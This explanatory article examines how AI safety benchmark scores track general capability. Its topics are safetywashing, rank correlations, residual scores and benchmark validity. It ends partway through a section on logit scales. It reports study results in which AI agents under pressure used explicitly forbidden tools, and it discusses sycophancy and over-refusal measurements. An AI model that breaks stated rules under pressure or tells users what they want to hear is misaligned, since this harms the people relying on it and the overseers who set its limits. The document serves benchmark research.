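# Separating AI safety scores from general capability: adjusted scores, Pareto plots and benchmark design

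## Why remove capability from a safety score?

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure whether a model tells the truth, refuses to help with crimes, avoids stereotypes or resists people who try to trick it. The tests now cover a wide range of behavior. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one model, has sections on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), hallucinations, deception of users, and monitorability (how well an overseer can detect bad behavior). Developers cite safety scores as evidence that a model is safe, and researchers cite them as evidence that a new method works.

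Many safety scores also rise when a model becomes more capable, so a higher score may not mean that anyone made the model safer. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove capability from the score, but each can give misleading results.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

General capability is the broad ability that makes a model do well on most knowledge, reasoning and task benchmarks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) links the term to things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. The idea is useful only if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, which has to be tested empirically.

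Researchers usually check whether a safety score tracks capability by calculating the correlation between the two scores across models. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the scores move together. At 1, the models lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted on the two scores; at −1, they lie on a falling one; near 0, there is no straight-line trend. A rank correlation, or Spearman correlation, uses each model's rank on the two scores instead of the scores themselves. It equals 1 whenever both scores put the models in the same order, even if the relationship is curved. This suits benchmarks, because scores flatten out as models approach the maximum.

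Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computed rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and nearly as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different types. Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Almost any test will put models in the same order if their release dates range from 2019 to 2025, but models released within a year of each other may change order from test to test. A correlation therefore depends on the set of models tested (the model panel) as well as the pair of benchmarks.

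Principal component analysis gives a more compact picture. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores along which the models differ most, and then the share of all the variation that this one sum accounts for. If the abilities were unrelated, no single sum would account for much. In fact the first component usually dominates:

- *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covered 77 open models, and the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation.
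- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method, factor analysis, to 156 models and 10 benchmarks. A single factor explained 75%.
- In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used only benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captured about half. A much smaller second component mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's.

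Psychologists have known this pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on diverse mental tests all correlate positively and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that the first component of human test scores typically explains 40–60% of the variation, whereas he found 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks. He also found signs that this share is falling. On a four-benchmark set, it fell from a peak of 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after models specialized for reasoning arrived, though the later figure rests on only four models.

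It is unclear why one dimension explains so much. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world. In both cases, if a safety benchmark depends partly on knowledge, reasoning or following instructions, its scores will probably rise with everything else.

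### A truthfulness test and a larger model

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. The test is meant to measure whether a model repeats human falsehoods, and it became a standard item in safety reports.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open models, includes TruthfulQA in a table of "automatic safety benchmarks". The table covers models before safety fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model specifically to behave safely. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), gave answers that were both truthful and informative 33.29% of the time. The largest, with 70 billion, did so 50.18% of the time. Scores also rose with size in the table's three other model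 families. A reader who relied on the table's heading would conclude that the 70-billion-parameter model was much safer than the smallest, although neither had yet been fine-tuned for safety.

The most likely explanation is that larger models know more. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 16 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that factual recall improved steadily as size multiplied, with size alone accounting for about 79% of the variation. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) includes SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, in a section on safety challenges. The larger model, o3, had an accuracy of 0.49, and the smaller o4-mini had 0.20. OpenAI called o4-mini's weaker result on a similar test about people "expected, as smaller models have less world knowledge".

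A model can have more knowledge without being more careful about the limits of that knowledge. On that same test about people, o3 was more accurate than its predecessor o1 (0.59 against 0.47) but hallucinated about twice as often (0.33 against 0.16) because it made more claims overall. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) similarly found that accuracy rose with size across many open models, but larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. A benchmark that counts correct answers will therefore mostly measure knowledge.

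Larger models have not always scored higher on TruthfulQA. When Lin and colleagues first tested GPT-3 and other models of the time, the largest were generally the least truthful, apparently because they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. Lin and colleagues were measuring truthfulness alone, while Meta also required answers to be informative, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The correlation between a safety score and capability can change with models and training methods.

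### Safetywashing and differential safety progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated the general problem in 2022 with a researcher who starts with model A and wants to improve a safety metric. Model B scores higher on the metric and is no more capable than A, while model C scores higher and is also more capable. Model B is clearly an improvement in safety. Model C is harder to judge, because greater intelligence can help a model avoid accidents but can also make it more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra capability a "capabilities externality", a side effect of work aimed at safety.

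One of their examples is truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty (roughly, whether it asserts what it believes). They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because AI developers improve accuracy anyway. More generally, they argue that safety research should improve safety beyond what would have happened by default.

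Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a group that also included Hendrycks and Mazeika, turned this argument into a measurement. They computed the correlation between safety benchmarks and general capability across dozens of models, and found it high for around half of the benchmarks. Two terms from their paper recur throughout this subject:

- **Safetywashing** is presenting capability improvements as safety advances.
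- **Differential safety progress** is improvement in safety beyond what the usual growth in capability would have brought.

Safetywashing can be unintentional. A company may want to look responsible, but a researcher may also be describing ordinary work in terms a grantmaker hopes to see, or a paper may count as safety research because a safety team wrote it. Ren and colleagues compare this with computer security, where people can easily tell a faster program from a more secure one. If they couldn't, someone could pass off a gain in speed as security research.

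The mislabeling matters because a more capable model is not necessarily less dangerous. It may repeat fewer misconceptions and also contain more information about building weapons. Mislabeling also diverts research money and attention from problems that will remain to problems that larger models would have solved anyway.

### Regression lines and residuals

Differential safety progress is defined by comparison with "the usual growth in capability", so measuring it requires an estimate of how much that growth would have changed safety scores. The standard tool is a regression line, the straight line that best fits models' capability and safety scores. It gives a predicted safety score for any level of capability. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one, so a positive residual means that a model scored better on safety than its capability would suggest.

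The table in *Llama 2* does not include such a line, but its twelve models from four families are enough to draw one. With size standing in for capability, the fitted line rises by about 5.4 points of TruthfulQA for each doubling in size, and the (ordinary) correlation between the score and the logarithm of size is 0.86. These are the results for the four Llama 2 models, with the share of toxic answers on another benchmark, ToxiGen, for comparison:

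| Parameters | TruthfulQA score | Score predicted from size | Residual | Toxic answers (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.29 | 30.60 | +2.69 | 21.25% |
| 13 billion | 41.86 | 35.43 | +6.43 | 26.10% |
| 34 billion | 43.45 | 42.93 | +0.52 | 21.19% |
| 70 billion | 50.18 | 48.56 | +1.62 | 24.60% |

The largest model beats the smallest by about 17 points on the raw score, but its residual is about one point lower. The line predicts nearly all of the apparent safety gain from size. Among these four models, the TruthfulQA score rises with every step up in size, so the rank correlation between them is 1, while the rank correlation between size and toxicity is 0. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but the contrast shows why it isn't safe to assume that all safety scores rise with capability.

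A residual also includes every other influence on the score that the line leaves out. Size is a crude measure of capability, and model families differ in their training data and methods. In *Predictable Confabulations*, for instance, Llama models consistently recalled more facts than their size predicted, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models recalled fewer. A positive residual on TruthfulQA could therefore come entirely from better factual training data or chance, rather than from honesty.

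### Three uses of a safety score

Whether to remove capability at all depends on what the score is for.

The raw score is usually the relevant one for people judging how risky a model is, for example before releasing or buying it. Someone who receives false medical advice is no better off because the model did well for its size, and a reduction in false answers still helps users when it comes from greater knowledge. The case is even clearer for dangerous capabilities, because the capability is itself the hazard and subtracting it would remove what the test is meant to measure. For its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran evaluations to assess whether its models had reached "High" or "Critical" levels of biological capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by Ren and his co-authors of their safetywashing study, calls tests of this kind "diagnostic" and distinguishes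 them from "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to optimize.

Suppose a developer releases a larger model that has also had new honesty training, and its TruthfulQA score rises by 17 points. Readers can't tell from the raw gain how much the training contributed, because the model's size also changed. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effects on both the safety metric and general capability, then check whether the balance between the two has improved.

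Funders and researchers also want to know which problems will persist as models improve, and a the correlation between safety scores and capability is itself informative about this. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* argues that problems closely tied to capability will shrink as capability grows, so safety researchers should concentrate on the rest. A possible confounder weakens this inference. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety work, as one commenter on the paper's summary pointed out, which could produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. One author agreed that the correlations are not evidence of a causal link, but defended them as a practical starting point.

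Researchers have proposed four main remedies. Residualization predicts each model's safety score from a measured proxy for capability (the capability covariate) and keeps the residual, the actual score minus the predicted one, as a capability-controlled score. A plot of safety against capability shows both scores and the Pareto frontier, which consists of the models that no other model beats on one score while matching or beating them on the other. A same-base comparison tests versions of a single underlying model with and without the safety technique. A capability-flat benchmark is designed so that its scores show little trend as general capability rises.

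Each remedy suits some of the three uses better than others. A same-base comparison is the most direct way to credit a technique, but it cannot rank models from different developers. Residuals can rank them, but a buyer who saw only the residual might choose a model that does well for its size and still gives more false answers than its rivals. A plot avoids that mistake by also showing the raw score. Forecasting which problems will persist requires the trend with capability, which residualization removes. Ren and colleagues favor building better benchmarks, because rules about how to use a score are easy to ignore. They note that early researchers studying how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them.

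## Which safety benchmarks rise with capability, and which do not?

In the first large measurement, published in 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on some safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, moral knowledge and human preferences, rise with general capability. Most tests of bias and jailbreak resistance had weak or moderately negative correlations with capability. Scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hazardous knowledge got clearly worse as models became more capable. Research on newer models broadly supports these findings, but it also suggests that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to how its scores change with capability.

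### How the 2024 study worked

The study covered 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They ranged in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to much larger ones such as Llama-3 70B.

Ren and colleagues needed a single number to stand for each model's general capability. They took scores on twelve benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense, and combined them as follows:

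1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component of the table.
4. Multiply each model's rescaled scores by the component's weights and add them up.

The first component explained 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The resulting capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86 and Llama-3 70B scored 4.58.

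They then reversed some of the safety scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For example, they measured the share of jailbreak attacks that failed. A benchmark's capability correlation is the Spearman correlation between its safety scores and the models' capability scores.

They also computed each benchmark's correlation with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When developers had not published this number, the researchers estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). This gave them figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute is a useful check because it doesn't depend on which capability benchmarks the researchers chose.

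These are the main results for chat models, with the original percentages converted to decimals:

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Oversight of models on hard tasks | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | GPQA | 0.78 | 0.77 |
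| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Bias | BBQ, disambiguated | 0.77 | not given |
| | Winogender | 0.76 | not given |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Robustness to altered or tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Human-written | −0.31 | −0.15 |
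| | TAP (written by an AI attacker) | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| | GCG (optimized strings of text) | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Ethical behavior in games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| | WMDP, chemistry | −0.81 | −0.83 |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | −0.86 | −0.86 |

Some of the high correlations are unsurprising given the questions in the benchmarks. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages. Both are in the table because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model on tasks that its human supervisors can't easily check. But the score on each is still just the share of questions a model gets right. Ren and colleagues describe such cases as examples of the "jangle fallacy", a term from psychology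 for the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names.

AdvGLUE tests robustness by taking questions from an ordinary language test, GLUE, and adding typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to cause errors. Scores on the ordinary questions had a capability correlation of 0.62, and scores on the altered questions had a correlation of 0.66, so the changes did not separate robustness from general ability. Jailbreak tests, which also use manipulated inputs, had negative correlations with capability.

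Results for base models were mostly similar, with correlations with capability of 0.70 for TruthfulQA, 0.64 for MT-Bench and −0.66 for sycophancy. The TruthfulQA correlation in base models weakens one possible explanation of the result, that chat training teaches capable models in particular to stop repeating falsehoods. Chat training may still strengthen the correlation, since it was higher among chat models.

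### What counts as a high correlation

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university admissions tests. Their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. They argue that a "safety" benchmark that correlates with capability about this strongly is not measuring anything very distinct.

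The comparison with 0.675 is somewhat unfair to the safety benchmarks, however. That figure describes pairs of single tests, whereas the capability score combines twelve. Combining tests averages out the quirks of each one, so other tests will tend to correlate better with the combination than with its parts. Suppose a thirteenth capability test correlated at 0.675 with each of the original twelve. Its correlation with their equally weighted sum would be

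12 × 0.675 ÷ √(12 + 132 × 0.675) ≈ 0.81.

The numerator adds up the new test's correlations with the twelve others, and the denominator is the standard deviation of those twelve tests' summed scores. The calculation assumes that every pair of tests has the average correlation, so 0.81 is approximate, but it is a better reference point for judging whether a benchmark tracks capability as closely as a capability test does. QuALITY, ETHICS, ANLI and TruthfulQA reach it, and MT-Bench and GPQA come close. Chatbot Arena and AdvGLUE fall well short, which suggests that they also measure something else.

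The exact threshold makes little difference for positive correlations, since only AdvGLUE++, at 0.46, lies between 0.40 and 0.60. It matters more for negative ones. Ren and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI's correlation of −0.50 as low, which makes sense given their concern about safetywashing, because a developer can't make a model look safer by increasing its capability if doing so lowers the score. But a correlation of −0.50 is not weak, and WMDP's correlations are as strong as any in the table. Comparing a model with others of similar capability therefore requires accounting for falling trends as well as rising ones.

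### Correlation and slope

A correlation measures how consistently safety scores rise with capability, but not how much they rise. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that the size of the increase may matter more for safetywashing. If a score hardly changes from the weakest model to the strongest, nobody will advertise the difference as a major advance, even if capability predicts the score well.

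For an ordinary correlation *r*, the slope of the regression line is

slope = *r* × (standard deviation of safety scores) ÷ (standard deviation of capability scores).

Two benchmarks can have the same correlation with capability even if scores rise much more with capability on one than on the other. For example, if both correlations are 0.8, but models' safety scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on the first benchmark and 1 point on the second, then an increase in capability of one standard deviation goes with a gain of 12 points on the first and 0.8 points on the second. If a new safety technique adds 5 points, a moderately more capable model would show the same gain on the first benchmark without the technique, but capability could not plausibly account for that gain on the second.

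The commenter suggested reporting the spread of scores alongside the correlation, or using only the slope. A co-author replied that they hadn't thought closely about which was preferable, and had chosen correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks. The co-author agreed that a benchmark with little spread is usually less open to safetywashing, because targeted safety work would stand out. But this isn't always true, and scores may also bunch together for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's quality. The paper mentions slope for a few benchmarks (high for ETHICS, low for MACHIAVELLI), but its tables contain only rank correlations, which ignore the size of the differences between models.

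*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 requests for help from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the usual advice. For example, a stateless person may risk detention by going to the police. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the user could act on the advice and whether it was safe to follow.

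Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not rise with capability, but they define capability as whether the user can act on the advice, not as general capability. Much of their evidence comes from comparing models by the same developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their capability measure but 0.09 points lower on safety. Across all 15 models, however, their published safety scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the benchmark's overall quality scores, which exclude safety. That is higher than any correlation in the 2024 table, though the same AI grader produced both sets of scores, which may inflate the correlation.

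The slope is much less impressive, since one extra point of overall quality is associated with only about half a point of safety, and the safest model scores just 3.08 out of 5. The four weakest models account for much of the trend. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.70 and the slope to about 0.3. So safety rises with quality on this benchmark, but someone choosing among the better models would gain little safety by picking the one with the highest quality.

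### Fifty-six benchmarks in 2026

The 2024 study compared each safety benchmark with capability, but not with other safety benchmarks said to measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons, using 17 capability benchmarks, 39 safety benchmarks and 53 models.

In the social sciences, convergent validity means that tests of the same concept should agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different concepts should agree less. If two bias benchmarks both measure the same kind of bias well, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should be closer to each other than to the ranking from a mathematics test.

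Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks under eleven concepts, four for capability and seven for safety. They put TruthfulQA under "knowledge", a capability concept, following an earlier evaluation project. They dropped four benchmarks because the best models barely outscored the median model, and four more because scores depended on whether models used the right answer format. They then computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

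Capability benchmarks correlated with one another about equally strongly whether or not they measured the same concept, which is what a single general capability would produce. Among benchmarks for the same concept, the average correlation was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability, and many pairs of bias or refusal benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. These low correlations could arise even if the benchmarks are good, because "bias", for instance, may cover several largely unrelated behaviors.

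For four safety concepts (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior), the benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. But in robustness checks by Desai and colleagues, these benchmarks' average absolute correlation with capability was only 0.04 higher than their average absolute correlation with other safety concepts. The gap was similar over time, at 0.04 among models released before October 2024 and 0.06 among later ones.

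Privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks had strongly negative correlations with capability. The unsafe-behavior result agrees with the 2024 results, since that group includes WMDP and a sycophancy test. One of the privacy tests checks whether models reveal people's email addresses, and a model that has memorized more of its training data presumably has more to reveal.

Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual items. They used a model from educational testing, in which each AI model *m* has an ability θ and each item *i* has a difficulty *b*:

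probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ)).

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the second version improves the AUC only slightly, one ability describes both benchmarks almost as well as two.

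| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks | 0.012 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behavior (reversed) and capability | 0.016 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this measure, an ethics benchmark resembles a typical capability benchmark more than two safety benchmarks with the same label resemble each other.

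Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests, while over-refusal tests measure whether it answers harmless ones. The average correlation between the two was −0.42, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. We would expect this if both partly measure how cautious a model is, and a capability score could not replace either.

The results are only indirect evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, because 43 of the 53 models tested were open, many of them small, and the closed ones were no newer than late 2025.

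### A bias test that measures reasoning

BBQ is the clearest example of a safety benchmark that mostly measures something other than safety. Its items describe a situation involving people from different social groups and ask a question about them. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say it can't tell. In the disambiguated version, the text contains the answer, and the model should give it even if it contradicts a stereotype.

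Ren and colleagues found that scores on the ambiguous version of the benchmark had a correlation of −0.37 with general capability, while scores on the disambiguated version had a correlation of 0.77. The disambiguated version is largely a reading test, and the benchmark's creators presented it as a point of comparison for the ambiguous one. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety metric.

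Desai and colleagues tested BBQ accuracy averaged over the two versions. An earlier factor analysis had linked it to reasoning, so they compared its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks to its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, again ignoring the sign. The correlation with reasoning was higher by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one of their examples, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly and misses that the text doesn't say, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

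Developers rely on BBQ to measure bias, but improvement on it from one model to the next may mostly reflect better reading and reasoning. Among the recent releases that Desai and colleagues checked, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

Scores on another bias test, the fairness part of DecodingTrust, can instead fall as models gain knowledge. The test asks models to use details such as age, education, race and sex to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it gives worse scores to models whose predictions differ more between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequalities may make more unequal predictions.

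### The effect of answer format

Benchmark scores can also correlate because the benchmarks collect and grade answers in the same way. Some use multiple choice, some compare a short answer with a fixed key, and others ask another AI model to grade a free response. Desai and colleagues used a regression to estimate how well shared format and shared concept each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. With the three formats kept separate, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between AI-graded benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format was 0.526, and shared concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

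The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, a refusal benchmark, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests. Among bias tests, scores for different groups, such as gender and race, on the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.72.

A safety benchmark may track capability because of its subject matter or because of its format. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and GPQA resemble ordinary capability tests in both, since they cover similar subjects and ask for short answers with a fixed key. Jailbreak tests differ in both, so comparing existing benchmarks can't fully separate the two explanations. Giving models the same items in several formats would be a better test.

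### Knowledge and propensity

Based on their ethics results, Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on knowledge tests may generally rise with capability, while scores on propensity tests may not. Propensity means what a model tends to do rather than what it knows or is able to do. Scores rise with capability on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognize morally relevant facts about everyday situations, but not on MACHIAVELLI or the sycophancy test, which measure propensity.

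*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this idea, because it was designed to keep ability from affecting the score. An AI agent gets a task and two tools that are each supposed to complete it. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain what harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or financial losses. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent eventually uses the forbidden tool. Using that tool takes no special skill, so a model can't easily get a good (low) score through incompetence.

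The models Sehwag and colleagues tested all knew they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, but they differed greatly in how often they followed that rule. When asked whether they were allowed to use it, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average. Under pressure, they used it in 46.9% of scenarios on average, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

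Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation with general capability of only about 0.10. They are inconsistent about whether this figure relates capability to safe or harmful behavior, but it is close to zero either way. It is also very uncertain because they tested only 12 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.50 to 0.64. They measured capability by rating on LMArena, where users vote on which of two answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues included the same platform, under its older name, as an alignment benchmark.

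Differences between developers may also hide trends. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool less often than the smaller o4-mini (15.8%) and o3-mini (33.2%), and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models used it less often than the smaller (55.4% against 66.5%). At Google, the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro used it more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0% against 68.0%). Capability could therefore help under some training methods and not others, even if the correlation across all the models is near zero.

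*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models for use in education, shows the influence of developers' choices even more clearly. Across nine models, safety correlated at −0.35 with general capability. But the three American general-purpose models declined only 39.5% to 50.4% of the requests they should have refused under the benchmark, while three of the four Chinese ones declined at least 94.7%. Some of these requests concerned topics sensitive specifically in China, and the gap was much larger on those. The negative correlation probably reflects where each developer directed its safety training more than any effect of capability.

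The rule of thumb fails in several other cases:

- **Sycophancy** is a propensity, but it has a strong relationship with capability. At −0.67, capability predicts it slightly better than it predicts Chatbot Arena ratings. Propensity tests may avoid a rising trend and still have a falling one.
- **Winogender and disambiguated BBQ** are supposed to reveal biased behavior, yet their scores rise with capability almost as steadily as those of a knowledge test.
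- **MT-Bench** scores how a model behaves in conversation, but people prefer competent answers, and so do the AI graders that stand in for them.
- **Calibration** can go either way on identical answers. One common formula, the Brier score, almost duplicates accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with it.

Ren and colleagues themselves warn that intuitive distinctions of this kind "should never be relied upon or taken seriously", especially without empirical testing.

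Why a model might lose points is a better guide to how scores will change with capability than whether the benchmark tests knowledge or behavior. Scores will tend to rise with capability if a less able model can fail an item by misreading it or not knowing a fact. They will tend to fall if doing the wrong thing takes ability, since a model can't, for example, reveal hazardous knowledge it doesn't have. Weak models can also seem safe because they say little. Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest that the vague answers of their weakest models may have avoided dangerous recommendations by recommending less. PropensityBench removes most of these ways for capability to affect scores, and its correlation with capability is correspondingly small. Considering why models lose points can suggest what to expect from a new benchmark, but it doesn't replace measuring the correlation. Desai and colleagues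 have released their data so that developers can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles.

A benchmark's correlation with capability can also change over time, as TruthfulQA's did, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* suggests that sycophancy's may change in the same way. WMDP's may already be changing. In 2024, a commenter on that summary predicted that WMDP's correlation would turn positive if developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their newest models. Refusals could have the same effect without removing any knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues sampled. They counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so this highly capable model's score was probably far below its actual level of hazardous knowledge.

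## How is a capability-controlled safety score computed?

Residualization identifies which models are safer than others of similar capability by giving each one a capability-controlled score. A capability correlation can't do this because it describes only the benchmark. The arithmetic of residualization is simple, and image recognition researchers used versions of it years before the current debate about safety benchmarks.

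### Fitting the line

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a model panel, and collect a safety score *S* and a capability covariate *C* for each model. (The choice of covariate can change the results.)
2. Find the line *S* = *a* + *bC* that fits the panel best, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the models. The slope *b* is the difference in safety that goes with a one-point difference in capability.
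3. Subtract each model's predicted score from its actual score. The residual is *e* = *S* − (*a* + *bC*).

Five imaginary models have an average capability of 60 and an average safety of 65. Multiplying each model's difference from the average capability by its difference from the average safety, then adding up the results, gives 660. The squared capability differences add up to 1,000. The slope *b* is therefore 660 / 1,000 = 0.66, and the intercept *a* is 65 − 0.66 × 60 = 25.4.

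| Model | Capability | Safety | Predicted safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 51.8 | −1.8 |
| B | 50 | 62 | 58.4 | +3.6 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 65.0 | −5.0 |
| D | 70 | 78 | 71.6 | +6.4 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 78.2 | −3.2 |

Model E has the second-highest raw safety score but a negative residual, because the line predicts 78.2 for a model that capable. Its residual is lower than Model A's, although its raw score is 25 points higher. Model D ranks first on both measures.

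### How the panel affects the result

Residuals from this kind of fit always average zero across the panel, so they can't show that the whole field became safer. If every developer adopted a new training method that added 10 points to all five safety scores, the intercept *a* would rise from 25.4 to 35.4 and every residual would stay the same. Residuals also always have zero correlation with the covariate on the fitted panel, so that zero isn't evidence that the adjustment worked.

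A model's residual also depends on which other models are in the panel. Adding a sixth model, F, with capability 90 and a mediocre safety score of 70, lowers the slope from 0.66 to about 0.45 and raises E's residual from −3.2 to +2.4. E now looks safer than expected, although E itself hasn't changed. Whoever chooses the panel therefore has some control over which models look good.

One solution is to fit the line to a fixed reference panel and then score new models against it. F has a residual of −14.8 on the original line, but only −7.0 when it is included in the fit, because it pulls the line toward itself. Models at either end of the capability range pull the line most, which is a problem when people care most about the most capable models. E has the same effect on the original line. A line fitted only to A, B, C and D predicts 83 for E, which would make its residual −8.0 instead of −3.2.

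*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) uses a related method called cross-fitting. It splits the data into five parts and predicts the scores in each part with a model fitted to the other four. The data are scores for individual answers rather than for AI models, but the method would also work for a large enough panel of models.

If the line is kept fixed, new models' residuals don't have to average zero, so a general improvement in safety would be visible. But if the new models are more capable than any in the reference panel, the researcher has to assume that the line also holds at higher capability levels.

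### Ceilings, curves and logit scales

A straight line is often the wrong shape because safety scores flatten out near 100%. Suppose five models with capabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have safety scores of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. These scores lie almost exactly on a smooth curve, so no model is unusually safe for its capability. But the best-fitting straight line gives residuals of −7.2, +4.0, +7.2, +2.4 and −6.4, and predicts an impossible 104.4% for the strongest model. The weakest and strongest models look unusually unsafe only because a straight line was fitted to a curve. The residuals still depend on capability, even though their correlation with it is zero.

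Researchers often deal with this by converting percentages to a logit scale before fitting the line. For a score *p*, written as a proportion,

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

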